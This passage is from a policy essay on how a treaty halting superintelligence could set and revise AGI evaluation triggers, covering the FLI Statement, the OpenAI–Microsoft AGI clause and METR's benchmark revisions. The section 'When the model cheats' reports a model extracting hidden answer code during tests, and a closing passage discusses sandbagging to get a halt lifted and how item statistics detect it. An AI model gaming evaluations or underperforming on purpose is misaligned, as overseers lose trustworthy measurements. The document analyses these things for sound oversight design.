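The moratorium could survive these exceptions because a minke hunt off Norway leaves blue whales in the Antarctic protected. A single exempt government could defeat an AI halt by building the system that all the others had agreed not to build, so drafters would have to rule out objections and reservations. They could penalize withdrawal but probably could not prevent it, and a government would have more reason to leave if it believed the others would never lift the halt.

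### Two conditions for superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a US-based organisation that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, released its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The Statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until two conditions are met. The first is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the second is "strong public buy-in". More than 32,000 people signed within days, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another prominent AI researcher.

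Supporters of a prohibition already describe superintelligence in two ways. The Statement's preamble refers to AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses "most". A system that significantly outperformed all humans on 60% of cognitive tasks would count as superintelligent only under the press release's wording.

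Max Tegmark, the institute's president, defended the Statement against the policy analyst Dean Ball in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate Shapira published in November 2025. Tegmark said the Statement's vagueness was deliberate. In his view, campaigners first show that the public wants some kind of ban, as they did with child pornography, and experts then work out the definitions. The host of The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, who signed the Statement, agreed with Ball that turning it into effective policy would not be easy.

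Vague wording also united people who wanted a ban for different reasons. According to Tegmark, the retired admiral Mike Mullen feared losing control of AI, Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders feared that workers would come to depend on handouts, and religious leaders worried about human dignity. Proof that engineers can control a superintelligence might satisfy Mullen, but it would not help workers who lost their jobs to the system. The majority that voted to halt whaling in 1982 had the same weakness, because its members had not agreed on what would allow whaling to resume.

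Ball predicted that this would happen with AI. He was not very worried about a panel that judged only whether a model might take over the world, but he expected politicians to add conditions, such as no job losses, that established industries could use to block useful systems. Tegmark agreed that this was a real danger. He said he would be happy to start with one light requirement, that a company make a good quantitative case that its system would not overthrow the US government.

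### Who would certify safety

The Statement does not specify who would decide whether scientists have reached a consensus. In the debate, Tegmark proposed a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), with independent experts who have no money at stake. Companies would have to quantify each system's harms and benefits, and the experts would approve or reject it. Ball replied that this was a licensing regime rather than a ban, and Tegmark did not dispute the description.

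His proposal is easier to put into practice than the Statement, but it sets a different condition. A regulator could approve a system on the advice of 12 experts while most of the field still thought it unsafe. Other supporters interpret the condition differently. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the Statement, described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures and "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Another signatory, thezvi, doubts in the blog post *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe, and would accept a sufficiently low risk instead. Before lifting a ban on these terms, the parties would have to decide whether they needed a consensus, a regulator's approval or a low enough estimate of risk.

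A numerical limit would at least make the disagreement visible. Tegmark cited nuclear power, where a company must show it expects less than one meltdown in 10,000 years. Engineers can build such an estimate from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable data for a superintelligence. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if AI stays unregulated. Ball put the chance of an AI takeover that kills large numbers of people at about 0.01%, though he later said he had made the figure up on the spot.

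Ball's more serious objection is that a ban could prevent scientists from gathering the evidence needed to lift it. He argued that researchers cannot establish whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it. If only an authorised group may do that, it gains a monopoly, which he also considers dangerous. He said he would have stayed silent if the Statement had opposed superintelligence for ever, without conditions. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed it, because he had assumed the conditions were a compromise to attract people like Ball.

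During the whaling moratorium, scientists could count living whales and test their procedure in computer simulations without killing any. AI researchers can study weaker systems during a halt, but they cannot be sure that a control method that works on those will work on a much more capable one. A treaty with the Statement's first condition would therefore have to specify which experiments remained legal, who could run them, and whether outside scientists could see the results. Without these rules, the halt could become permanent even if every party wanted to end it.

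### Who would certify public support

"Strong public buy-in" could refer to opinion polls, referendums or votes in parliament, and the Statement does not specify which countries count. Levels of support also depend heavily on the question, as the institute's own American poll shows. Hardin reports that 64% thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, while 5% supported the present unregulated development. Tegmark then claimed that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", a figure that appears to include everyone outside the 5%, even the undecided. A government that wanted to lift a ban could interpret polls just as loosely in its own favour.

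Votes in national legislatures would be harder to manipulate than polls, and they would produce a recorded decision. They would carry less weight in China, where the ruling party controls the legislature. A free poll or referendum there is no more likely than a free vote in the legislature. The parties might have to accept that this condition would restrain some governments much more than others.

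### If no one is named

Suppose a treaty copies both conditions word for word. Some years later, the United States announces that its leading scientists consider superintelligence controllable and that 60% of Americans support building it. China's scientists disagree. If nobody is assigned to certify that the conditions have been met and no court can settle the dispute, American companies could resume work while the US government insisted that it was still complying.

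The parties could avoid this by requiring every government to agree that both conditions hold. China could then keep the halt in place for commercial reasons. The United States could still give notice and leave, as Japan did after the Commission rejected its proposal.

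## How to tell a justified revision from a moved goalpost

Moving the goalposts means changing a criterion because of the verdict it is about to produce, rather than because it measures badly. A government that dislikes a verdict doesn't have to leave the treaty if it can change the test. It will rarely admit that motive and will more likely point to a real defect in the test, which it can usually find because AI benchmarks have so many. The wording of a change may therefore be identical whether the revision is justified or not.

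Suppose a test battery has 500 questions and a threshold of 90%. A model answers 452 correctly, or 90.4%, so its developer must stop training. The developer's government hires reviewers to check the questions that the model got right, and they find 25 that accept wrong answers. Without those, the score is 427 out of 475, or 89.9%, and training can continue. A rival government's reviewers check the 48 questions that the model got wrong and find five with errors in the answer key. Without those, the score is 452 out of 495, or 91.3%. Both teams found real errors, but each checked only the questions whose removal would help its side.

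Readers cannot reliably tell from the text even whether anyone has changed the test. The Reagan administration reinterpreted the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty without changing its wording. In 2009, WHO changed its public description of a pandemic but not the test that its Director-General applied.

### Why a government may regret its own trigger

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) why even a well-meaning government may abandon a promise that it was right to make. In one of their examples, a government wants to keep houses off a flood plain, so it promises never to pay for flood defences. But if people build there anyway, protecting them is better than letting them drown, so the government will build levees. People expect this, so they build. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. The plan that was best in advance is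 no longer best when the time comes to carry it out, even though the government has learned nothing new and nobody has bribed it.

A promise to halt AI development could fail in the same way. If companies believe it, they won't pay for data centres that are useful only for training beyond the threshold. A company that doubts it might spend billions on such a data centre and train a model that scores 88% against a threshold of 90%. By then the company can't recover the money, a halt would hurt investors and employees, and one more training run would cost little by comparison. Raising the threshold to 95% may then look reasonable to the government, and the company could have predicted this before it started building.

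Governments may be tempted to avoid a halt because they will probably be uncertain about the danger, and because much of the harm could fall on other countries while the tax revenue and military advantage would come to their own. A government that was certain the next model would cause a catastrophe would not have this temptation.

Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, so that everyone can see when a government departs from them, and procedures that make the rules slow to change except in an emergency. They suggested, for example, that new monetary and fiscal rules take effect only after two years. A similar delay would stop a government from changing an AI test to avoid a result it already faces. But their advice works best when the measure stays accurate, and a benchmark like ARC-AGI-2 can stop being useful in less than two years.

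Regulatory capture can weaken a trigger even if the government stays committed to it. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A rule may be worth billions to a few companies and very little to any one voter, so the companies pay for lawyers and experts while hardly anyone else follows the details. AI companies also hold most of the evidence. A frontier developer can send ten engineers to argue about a test harness, while a small country may have nobody who can answer them.

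Regulatory capture can happen without money. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, the legal scholar James Kwak describes how regulators can come to share an industry's outlook because they share backgrounds and social circles with the people they regulate. This is a particular risk in AI, where evaluators and developers come from the same small field.

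Carpenter and Moss also warn against seeing capture everywhere. They say anyone alleging it should show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it, and that the industry intended and caused the move. Few accusations of moving the goalposts could meet that standard, and those made by WHO's critics in 2009 did not. A treaty body would do better to examine the circumstances of a revision, which it can check, than to try to prove a motive.

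### An audit for definitions of AGI

Aguilera Briones proposes a way to do this, the Definitional Alignment Framework for AGI, or DAF-AGI, in a preprint from June 2026. It rates a definition as low, partial or high on five criteria:

- whether competent people could turn it into a test and agree on the result
- whether it requires breadth that nobody can narrow after seeing a system's results
- whether it states how far the system must act on its own
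- whether it specifies the standard of comparison, such as which humans
- whether its procedure is stable over time

Procedural stability is the most important criterion for judging a revision. A definition meets this criterion if its drafters set the threshold in advance, record every change, keep earlier results interpretable, and apply changes only to later results. It fails if anyone can alter the threshold after seeing the results, however trustworthy that person is.

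The framework also includes an unrated audit. The auditor records who wrote the criterion, who has a material interest in the verdict, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can verify the finding or appeal, and who may revise the criterion and what they must disclose. Aguilera Briones keeps the audit separate because good procedure and independent control do not always go together. An independent institute could keep poor records, and a company could keep perfect ones while writing, applying and revising its own test.

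His rating of the ARC tests shows how strict the stability criterion is. He thinks the ARC Prize Foundation handled the change from the first version to the second very well, because it numbered the versions, justified the change publicly and applied it only to new results. He still rates the approach only "partial" for stability, because the second version was so much harder that people could not compare scores on the two. The economic, psychometric and DeepMind definitions also get "partial", and definitions based on outperforming people at selected tasks get "low", so none of the definitions he rated gets "high".

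DAF-AGI is one author's preprint, and nobody has validated it. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, rated them and ran the demonstration himself. He acknowledges that independent raters might disagree with him, that nobody has applied the framework to cases he did not select, and that he would benefit professionally if institutions adopted it. His ratings therefore deserve little weight, but the reasons behind his questions do not depend on those ratings.

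He also designed the framework to judge public claims that AGI has arrived, not to trigger a halt. He notes that a definition meant to prompt early protective action could reasonably accept more false alarms. A treaty body that followed DAF-AGI closely might therefore put the parties at risk by waiting for a clearer result.

### Four questions about a revision

With that caution, his two sets of checks reduce to four questions that a treaty body could ask about any proposed change:

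- Did someone demonstrate the flaw without relying on the verdict?
- Does the change apply only to later evaluations?
- Can people still compare old results with new ones?
- Who gains from the change, and who controls it?

Reviewers in the 500-question example could show a flaw independently of the verdict by checking every question, or a random sample, without knowing which ones the model had passed. When the flaw was found matters less, because people look harder for errors when a lot depends on the result, and a wrong answer in the key is still wrong if a company's lawyer found it the day before certification. The body should ask whether a competent reviewer who had never seen the score would have made the same change.

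Prospective revision, which applies only to evaluations begun after the change takes effect, stops a party from cancelling a verdict it already knows. But it also leaves known mistakes in place until someone evaluates the model again. If a faulty test triggered the halt too soon, the company has to stay idle in the meantime. Worse, if the test missed a dangerous system, the company can keep training under a finding that everyone now knows is wrong.

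Even small differences between results need a recorded explanation. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64* reports that Hendrycks and colleagues hoped their psychometric definition would stop AGI from being a "constantly moving goalpost". The newsletter gives GPT-5's total score as 58%, while their project page gives 57%. Under a treaty with a threshold of 58%, that one-point difference would decide whether training stopped, so the parties would need to know which figure was current and why the other had changed.

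Almost every revision benefits someone, including the correct ones, so a sponsor's interest in a proposal is a reason to check it more closely, not to reject it. Aguilera Briones takes the same view of authorship. A proposal deserves more trust when it hurts its sponsor. For example, a developer might report that an error in the answer key had lowered its model's score and postponed a halt.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

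OpenAI and Microsoft have already revised a contract that depended on AGI, which makes it the closest thing to a tested generality trigger, although it did not halt anything. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, and the two companies agreed that some of Microsoft's rights would end once OpenAI achieved AGI.

| Terms | Who determined that OpenAI had reached AGI | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
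| Early partnership | OpenAI | Whether Microsoft's licence covered a new system |
| 2023, as reported | Unclear, but the reported test was at least $100 billion in profits | Microsoft's access to later technology |
| October 2025 | OpenAI would declare it and an expert panel would verify it | Microsoft's exclusive rights, revenue sharing, and possibly its rights to research methods |
| April 2026 | The companies did not say | No longer OpenAI's payments to Microsoft |

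Under the initial arrangement, which OpenAI described on a 2023 web page about its structure, OpenAI's board would determine when the company had attained AGI, and Microsoft's licence would cover only technology from before that point. OpenAI could therefore end some of Microsoft's rights by deciding on its own that it had attained AGI.

In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that the companies had agreed in 2023 to a profit test, under which OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. The personal blog monkfrom.earth dates this version of the clause to December 2024, the month the report appeared. Neither company mentioned the figure in its announcements of October 2025 or April 2026.

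Profit would be a poor measure of generality, because a company can make large profits from a narrow product or lose money on a general one while it builds data centres. But accountants can verify profits, and the profit test would have given Microsoft some protection against an early declaration of AGI by OpenAI.

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI announced an agreement with Microsoft that added an outside expert panel to verify AGI but made less depend on the panel's verdict (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI, and the companies would share revenue until the panel verified it. Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. But its rights to models and products would now run through 2032 and include systems built after AGI.

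Under the announced terms, the panel would verify a declaration by OpenAI but had no stated power to begin an inquiry itself. That works in a contract where OpenAI could gain by declaring AGI, but under a halt a developer could avoid certification by never making a declaration. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* also reports that the companies had not disclosed the panel's members, its criteria or what AGI meant. In a joint podcast, chief executives Sam Altman and Satya Nadella made clear that they had no shared definition.

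On 27 February 2026 the companies said in a joint statement, quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. Two months later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft's licence to models and products would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. The announcement, which Microsoft also published, did not mention AGI or the panel.

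Willison (2026) concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in effect, and Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses the company, also read the wording as ending the "until AGI" condition. Both are right about the payments, but the companies did not say in April what would happen to Microsoft's rights to research methods, so the panel may still have some function.

The four questions have only partial answers here. The companies did not identify a flaw in the definition or the panel in either announcement, and in April they gave simplicity and predictability as reasons for the new terms. Both changes appear to have been prospective, since OpenAI had not announced a declaration of AGI that the changes could undo. Nobody can say whether results under the old and new terms are comparable, because the companies never published a test.

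It is also hard to say whether Microsoft or OpenAI gained from the change. If the panel had verified AGI in 2028, the October terms would have ended revenue sharing then, though some payments might have come later. Under the April terms, OpenAI keeps paying through 2030 unless it reaches the cap first. The change would therefore favor Microsoft if AGI were verified in 2028, but OpenAI if AGI came only after 2030, because of the new end date. The companies did not announce the size of the cap, and nobody knows what the panel would have decided.

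The April change also came about four months before Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested that people might date the creation of AGI to GPT-6 Astra. The timing doesn't prove anything about motives, but it shows that the old terms could have become awkward, because Microsoft might have asked whether his remark counted as a declaration of AGI.

OpenAI and Microsoft wanted different things from the clause in their contract, so neither could easily loosen it at the other's expense. A halt treaty might lack this safeguard, because governments whose companies are all approaching the threshold may agree to raise it together, and the people who would bear the risk have no vote. Similarly, Aguilera Briones observes that countries using definitions written elsewhere are not parties to such contracts and cannot contest changes to the definitions. He argues that these countries could at least build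 the expertise to challenge a definition, which costs far less than building advanced AI.

### METR's new tasks

METR's time horizon is a useful comparison because METR has published its revisions along with their effects. The measure describes how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model becomes likely to fail. METR pays skilled people to do the tasks, or estimates how long they would take, and has each model attempt every task several times. It then fits this curve to the results:

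p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task of length t, and β controls how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). With h at 12 hours and β at 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 1 hour 11 minutes. A treaty with a threshold of "eight hours" would therefore also have to specify the required success rate.

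In version 1.1, which METR (2026) released in January, the number of tasks rose from 170 to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. The results for some models changed a great deal:

| Model | Old 50% horizon | New 50% horizon | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
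| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

Under a treaty with a three-hour threshold, GPT-5 would not have triggered a halt in August 2025, when METR first measured it, but would have in January 2026, although the model had not changed.

Most of the removals and updates look like justified corrections. METR found tasks with confusing instructions, faulty scoring or shortcuts that models could exploit, and a reviewer could see these defects without knowing which model would benefit from the change. The additions are harder to judge. They passed METR's quality checks, but METR acknowledges that it had no rigid criteria for selecting them and that they probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old tasks. A body that wanted a particular verdict could choose well-made tasks that made that verdict more likely.

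Version 1.1 also shows how applying a change only to future certifications can conflict with keeping results comparable. METR compared the versions by re-estimating results for 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. If a treaty body treated such estimates as new certifications, it would be applying the revised test retroactively. It could avoid this by rescoring old systems only for comparison and leaving their certifications unchanged until a new evaluation. It would also have to keep the old systems available. METR left out some models because companies no longer offered them.

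At the same time, METR switched from its own testing software to a program developed by the UK AI Security Institute. To separate the effects of the two changes, it tested five models on the old tasks with both programs. With the new software, the estimate for o3 fell from 94 to 78 minutes, while the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. METR concluded that the task changes and random variation mattered more overall than the software. Without this test, outsiders could not have told which change had moved a score.

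### A mistake and several reasonable choices

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected an error in its statistical model. A penalty meant to keep the curves from becoming too steep had made them all slightly too shallow. Removing its effect lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026). A 20% correction would reduce a 15-hour horizon to 12 hours, below a threshold of 13.

The correction is a very clear case of a justified revision, even though a developer just above the threshold would have welcomed it. Others can check the calculation with METR's published analysis code, and METR applied the fix to every model. It also recorded the fix and its date in the public log on its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* page.

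METR then examined other choices that were not mistakes. Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest horizon of the models it had measured at the time, and its result depended heavily on them:

| Method | 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method after the correction | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | About 9 hours |
| Adjust for errors in the estimated task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes, very uncertain |
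| Use only private tasks | 7 hours 11 minutes |

In the second row, giving the model extra successes lowers its horizon, which seems strange at first. Occasional failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, which raises the estimate for long tasks. Removing those failures lets the curve fall more steeply and reach 50% at a shorter task length.

If the threshold were eight hours, Opus 4.6 would meet the trigger by the first two methods but not by the other two. Asking whether anyone had demonstrated a flaw would not settle which method to use. One government could defend using only the private tasks by arguing that a developer might have trained on the public ones, and another could reply that leaving out the public tasks discards good evidence. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspected that a few tasks had simply had a large influence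 on the result.

METR compared different curves using a test that did not depend on a preferred verdict. It fitted each curve while leaving out a family of similar tasks, then checked how well the curve predicted the models' results on that family. A curve with the same slope for every model predicted best. A treaty body could agree in advance to use whichever curve predicted best in such a test. But it would still have to decide which tasks to include, which METR considers the largest source of uncertainty.

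### When the model cheats

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in METR's tests more often than any public model METR had previously evaluated with the same basic testing software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. In another it put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR (2026) calculated three results in June:

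| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of the three results robust. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several informative long tasks, and the highest result was far above the 16 hours at which METR considers its tasks unreliable.

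If a treaty had set a 12-hour threshold using METR's method, Sol would have reached it under the other two rules but not under the standard one. The standard rule existed before Sol's test, so applying it would not have moved the goalposts. That rule also makes sense for a researcher who wants to know whether a model can do the assigned work.

Counting exploits as failures makes less sense for a halt. A model that finds and exploits a weakness in its testing environment has shown an ability that might worry the parties, yet the rule lowers its score. A developer could benefit from a model that cheated, because the lower score could keep it below the threshold for a halt. Counting every exploit as a success would also be wrong, because copying an answer to a 30-hour task doesn't show that the model could do 30 hours of work.

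The parties could have a good safety reason to change the rule after seeing Sol's results, but they would be choosing among three numbers whose consequences they already knew. They could apply the new rule only to later evaluations, but Sol's result would then stay at 11.3 hours even if they now thought the old rule missed the danger. The parties can use the four questions to identify this choice, but the questions don't settle it.

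METR's next major revision raises a different difficulty. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the new results in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. For example, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

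METR explained why it needed longer tasks before it added them. Its progress report for February described the task set expanded in January as "nearly saturated" and called for longer tasks (METR, 2026). A critic could still say that METR added tasks that machines fail just as they were mastering the old ones, but the report is good evidence that the longer tasks addressed a known problem. The report doesn't settle whether a generality trigger should include judgement, which depends on what the parties fear.

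### Evidence that the developer controls

Even an evaluator with good methods may not control what it publishes. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR reports that their review did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

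Anthropic had a similar opportunity with Claude Opus 5.5 in September. METR (2026) drafted a summary of its evaluation, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR had ten business days of access for its capability tests and did not try to verify whether the model had crossed a threshold in Anthropic's policy.

Two months later, a dispute about one of those thresholds showed why such control matters. METR had studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research from August to October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying it could help other developers move faster.

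Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of the report and Anthropic's safety policy, the company appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". She was giving her view, not certifying that the threshold had been crossed. thezvi quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI means recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors.)

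Suppose Anthropic now proposed measuring acceleration against a different period. It would have a reasonable argument, because METR itself warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent speed-up look larger than it was. But Anthropic would be changing the baseline after a METR researcher had said that the company had crossed the threshold. Outsiders could see who gained from the change, but they couldn't tell whether the flaw in the old baseline was real, because they would still lack most of the best evidence.

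## Rules that bind the body that revises the test

The four questions about a revision can help outsiders notice when the test has been changed unfairly, but they don't prevent such changes. To prevent them, the parties need rules that the revising body must follow even when most of its members would rather not.

### Separate writers, testers and revisers

A treaty can divide control of the test so that no one body writes, runs and revises it. The parties would agree on the test's purpose, a design group would write the questions, a testing institute would run the test and issue certifications, and a revision committee would decide on changes. This separation would prevent the institute from changing the threshold because it disliked a result, and the committee from running the test to get a result it wanted.

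Scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks that an AI system carries out by typing commands into a computer, show why it matters who does the testing. OpenAI reports a score of 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra in its launch announcement. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, ran every task three times and got 59.1%. If a treaty had set a threshold of 58%, training would have had to stop under Artificial Analysis's result but not under OpenAI's. One task is worth about 1.5 points, so the 1.2-point gap may well be noise, and OpenAI had no halt to avoid by reporting a lower score. But the treaty would still have to specify whose result counted and how many runs were needed, since testers differ on this too. METR, for example, typically has a model attempt each of its tasks eight times.

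The separation fails if the bodies depend on the same funder. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China, as the council's first members, fund the technical body and adopt its budget by consensus. Either country could hold up the budget when the body was about to rule against it. Funding fixed for several years would help. The draft protects better against dismissal, because the council can recall the Director-General only by consensus, so neither country should be able to do so alone.

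The separation also fails if the testing institute can choose the harness. The design group should therefore specify the harness along with the questions, and the institute should refer any doubt about the harness to the revision committee before running the test.

### A purpose that every revision must serve

Like the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty on AI generality could state its purpose in the main text and leave the details to an annex. The purpose might be to identify systems that can do most cognitive work without human help. The committee that revises the annex could then replace a faulty memory test, but it could not choose to test only programming just because programming is easier to score.

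A purpose as vague as "to prevent dangerous AI" would let the committee defend almost any change. The parties should therefore also list the domains that the battery must cover and fix their weights. Otherwise the committee could change the result without altering any question. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines average scores from many benchmarks, acknowledges that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves gives it roughly double the weight.

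Suppose a battery averages ten domain tests, and a system scores 93 in nine of them and 70 in memory. Its average is 90.7, above the halt threshold of 90. If the committee splits the memory test into two halves of equal difficulty and averages all 11 tests, the score falls to 88.8 and the halt ends. Fixing each domain's weight would prevent this. Artificial Analysis did something similar in September 2026, when it replaced two of the tests in its Intelligence Index but kept the four category weights the same.

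### One system, two scores

An invented case shows what rules about timing can and cannot do. A test battery has a threshold of 90. On 1 March a system scores 91 on version 1, the institute certifies it, and training stops in every member state. On 1 June the revision committee introduces version 2 with the same threshold. On 10 June the same system scores 84 on version 2.

| Rule | The March certification | Training after 10 June |
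|---|---|---|
| Retrospective revision | The 84 replaces the 91, so the certification lapses | Resumes |
| Prospective revision, with repeat evaluations on request | Stands until the June evaluation replaces it | Resumes |
| Prospective revision, with no repeat evaluations | Stands | Stays halted |
| A trigger once met stays met | Stands, and the 84 is only evidence | Stays halted until a separate decision lifts the halt |

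Retrospective revision lets the committee cancel a verdict it already knows. Prospective revision is meant to prevent this, but in the second row it delays the same outcome by only nine days. The June evaluation began after version 2 took effect, so everyone has obeyed the rule. Banning repeat evaluations would prevent this outcome, but it would also leave no way to correct a false alarm.

Under the last rule, a halt stays in force until the parties lift it, even if the condition that triggered it no longer holds. The developer can show the 84 to the parties, who then decide whether to lift the halt under conditions they wrote beforehand. If they wrote none, the halt may persist like the whaling moratorium, which members have never agreed to end.

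The opposite problem arises when a system scores 88 on version 1, below the threshold, but would score 93 on version 2, above it. Under prospective revision, its developer can keep training until someone retests the system, and the developer has no reason to request a retest. A rule that keeps a met trigger in force doesn't help, because this system never met the trigger. The treaty could require the institute to retest, within 30 days of a new version taking effect, every system that had scored within ten points of the threshold. These would be new evaluations, so the revision would still be prospective.

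### Linking the two versions

The parties can't tell what the 84 means until they know why the score fell. Version 2 may be harder, or leaked answers may have raised the score on version 1. Examiners who set a new paper every year have the same problem and solve it by linking: they work out what score on one version shows the same ability as a given score on the other. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes two usual links, questions that appear in both versions and test-takers who sit both.

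Suppose each version of the invented battery has 200 questions, and version 2 keeps 50 of the old ones and replaces 150. The Rasch model, which *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) uses to place new questions on an existing scale, gives the chance that a system of ability θ correctly answers a question of difficulty β:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

To keep the arithmetic short, let every question in version 1 have a difficulty of zero. A system that can just reach 90% then has an ability of ln(0.90/0.10), or about 2.2. The institute gives the shared and the new questions to a panel of older systems. One of them answers 75% of the shared questions correctly and 57% of the new ones. Since ln(0.75/0.25) − ln(0.57/0.43) is about 0.8, the new questions are harder by 0.8. If the rest of the panel gives similar figures, the institute can calculate how the borderline system would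 do on version 2:

- Shared questions: 90% of 50, or 45 correct
- New questions: 80% of 150, or 120 correct
- Total: 165 out of 200, or 82.5%

A score of 82.5 on version 2 therefore shows the same ability as 90 on version 1, so the system that scored 84 still meets the original standard. By leaving the threshold at 90, the committee raised the level of ability needed to trigger a halt.

The size of the correction depends on a system's score. A system that scored 75 on version 1 would score about 62 on version 2, a drop of 13 points instead of seven or eight. The panel therefore needs to include systems close to the threshold as well as weaker ones.

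Linking is easier for machines than for people in one respect, because an institute can run all its panel systems on both complete versions, while examiners can seldom ask every pupil to answer every question. The difficulty is having enough systems. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared the two versions of METR's time horizon using the seven systems with results on both. On logarithmic scales, the slope of the new horizons against the old was 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. A slope of 1 would mean that the new version multiplied every horizon by the same factor. At a slope of 1.206, a system with twice another's horizon on the old version has about 2.3 times the other's horizon on the new one.

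With seven systems, an analyst can reliably detect only a large distortion. Costa estimates that an analyst would need about 31 systems to have an 80% chance of detecting a slope that was off by 10%, if the noise and the spread of scores stayed the same. Since few companies build frontier systems, a treaty body would have to keep old ones running to have enough.

The result can also depend on the scale the analyst picks. Costa compared six systems on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope relating the two sets of scores was 0.976 on the log-odds scale that the Rasch model uses, but 1.312 on plain percentages. From the same scores, one committee member could report that the tests differed by a simple shift, because the first slope is close to 1, and another could use the second slope to deny it. The parties should choose the scale before they see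 any results.

No conversion can preserve old verdicts if the new version puts the systems in a different order. This happened when Artificial Analysis revised its index in September. The older scores below are from OpenAI's launch table:

| System | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.7 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1 | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.1 | 50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.2 | 53 |
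| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.9 | 47 |

A threshold of 62 on the older version would have caught the three Claude models and missed the two from OpenAI. No threshold on version 4.3 gives the same result, because 50 also catches Astra and 51 misses Claude Fable 5. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) links tests with curves that always rise with ability, so the linked tests all rank models in the same order, and its method would need an optional correction for particular tasks to account for the change. Some of the gaps in the table are small enough to be noise. But Artificial Analysis had also added harder and more realistic work, so the new order may be the better one. The parties would have to decide whether measuring that work serves the treaty's purpose. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gives Astra 57, which matches neither figure in the table.

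A developer that wants the halt lifted also has a reason to make its system underperform in June. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found that question-by-question statistics can reveal naive sandbagging (crude, deliberate underperformance). For instance, a system that failed easy questions while passing hard ones would stand out, but one that failed only the hardest questions would be much more difficult to catch. The paper also found that the same methods can detect when a company has swapped the model behind an online service, so the institute could check that it was testing the same system as in March.

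### Voting to tighten and voting to loosen

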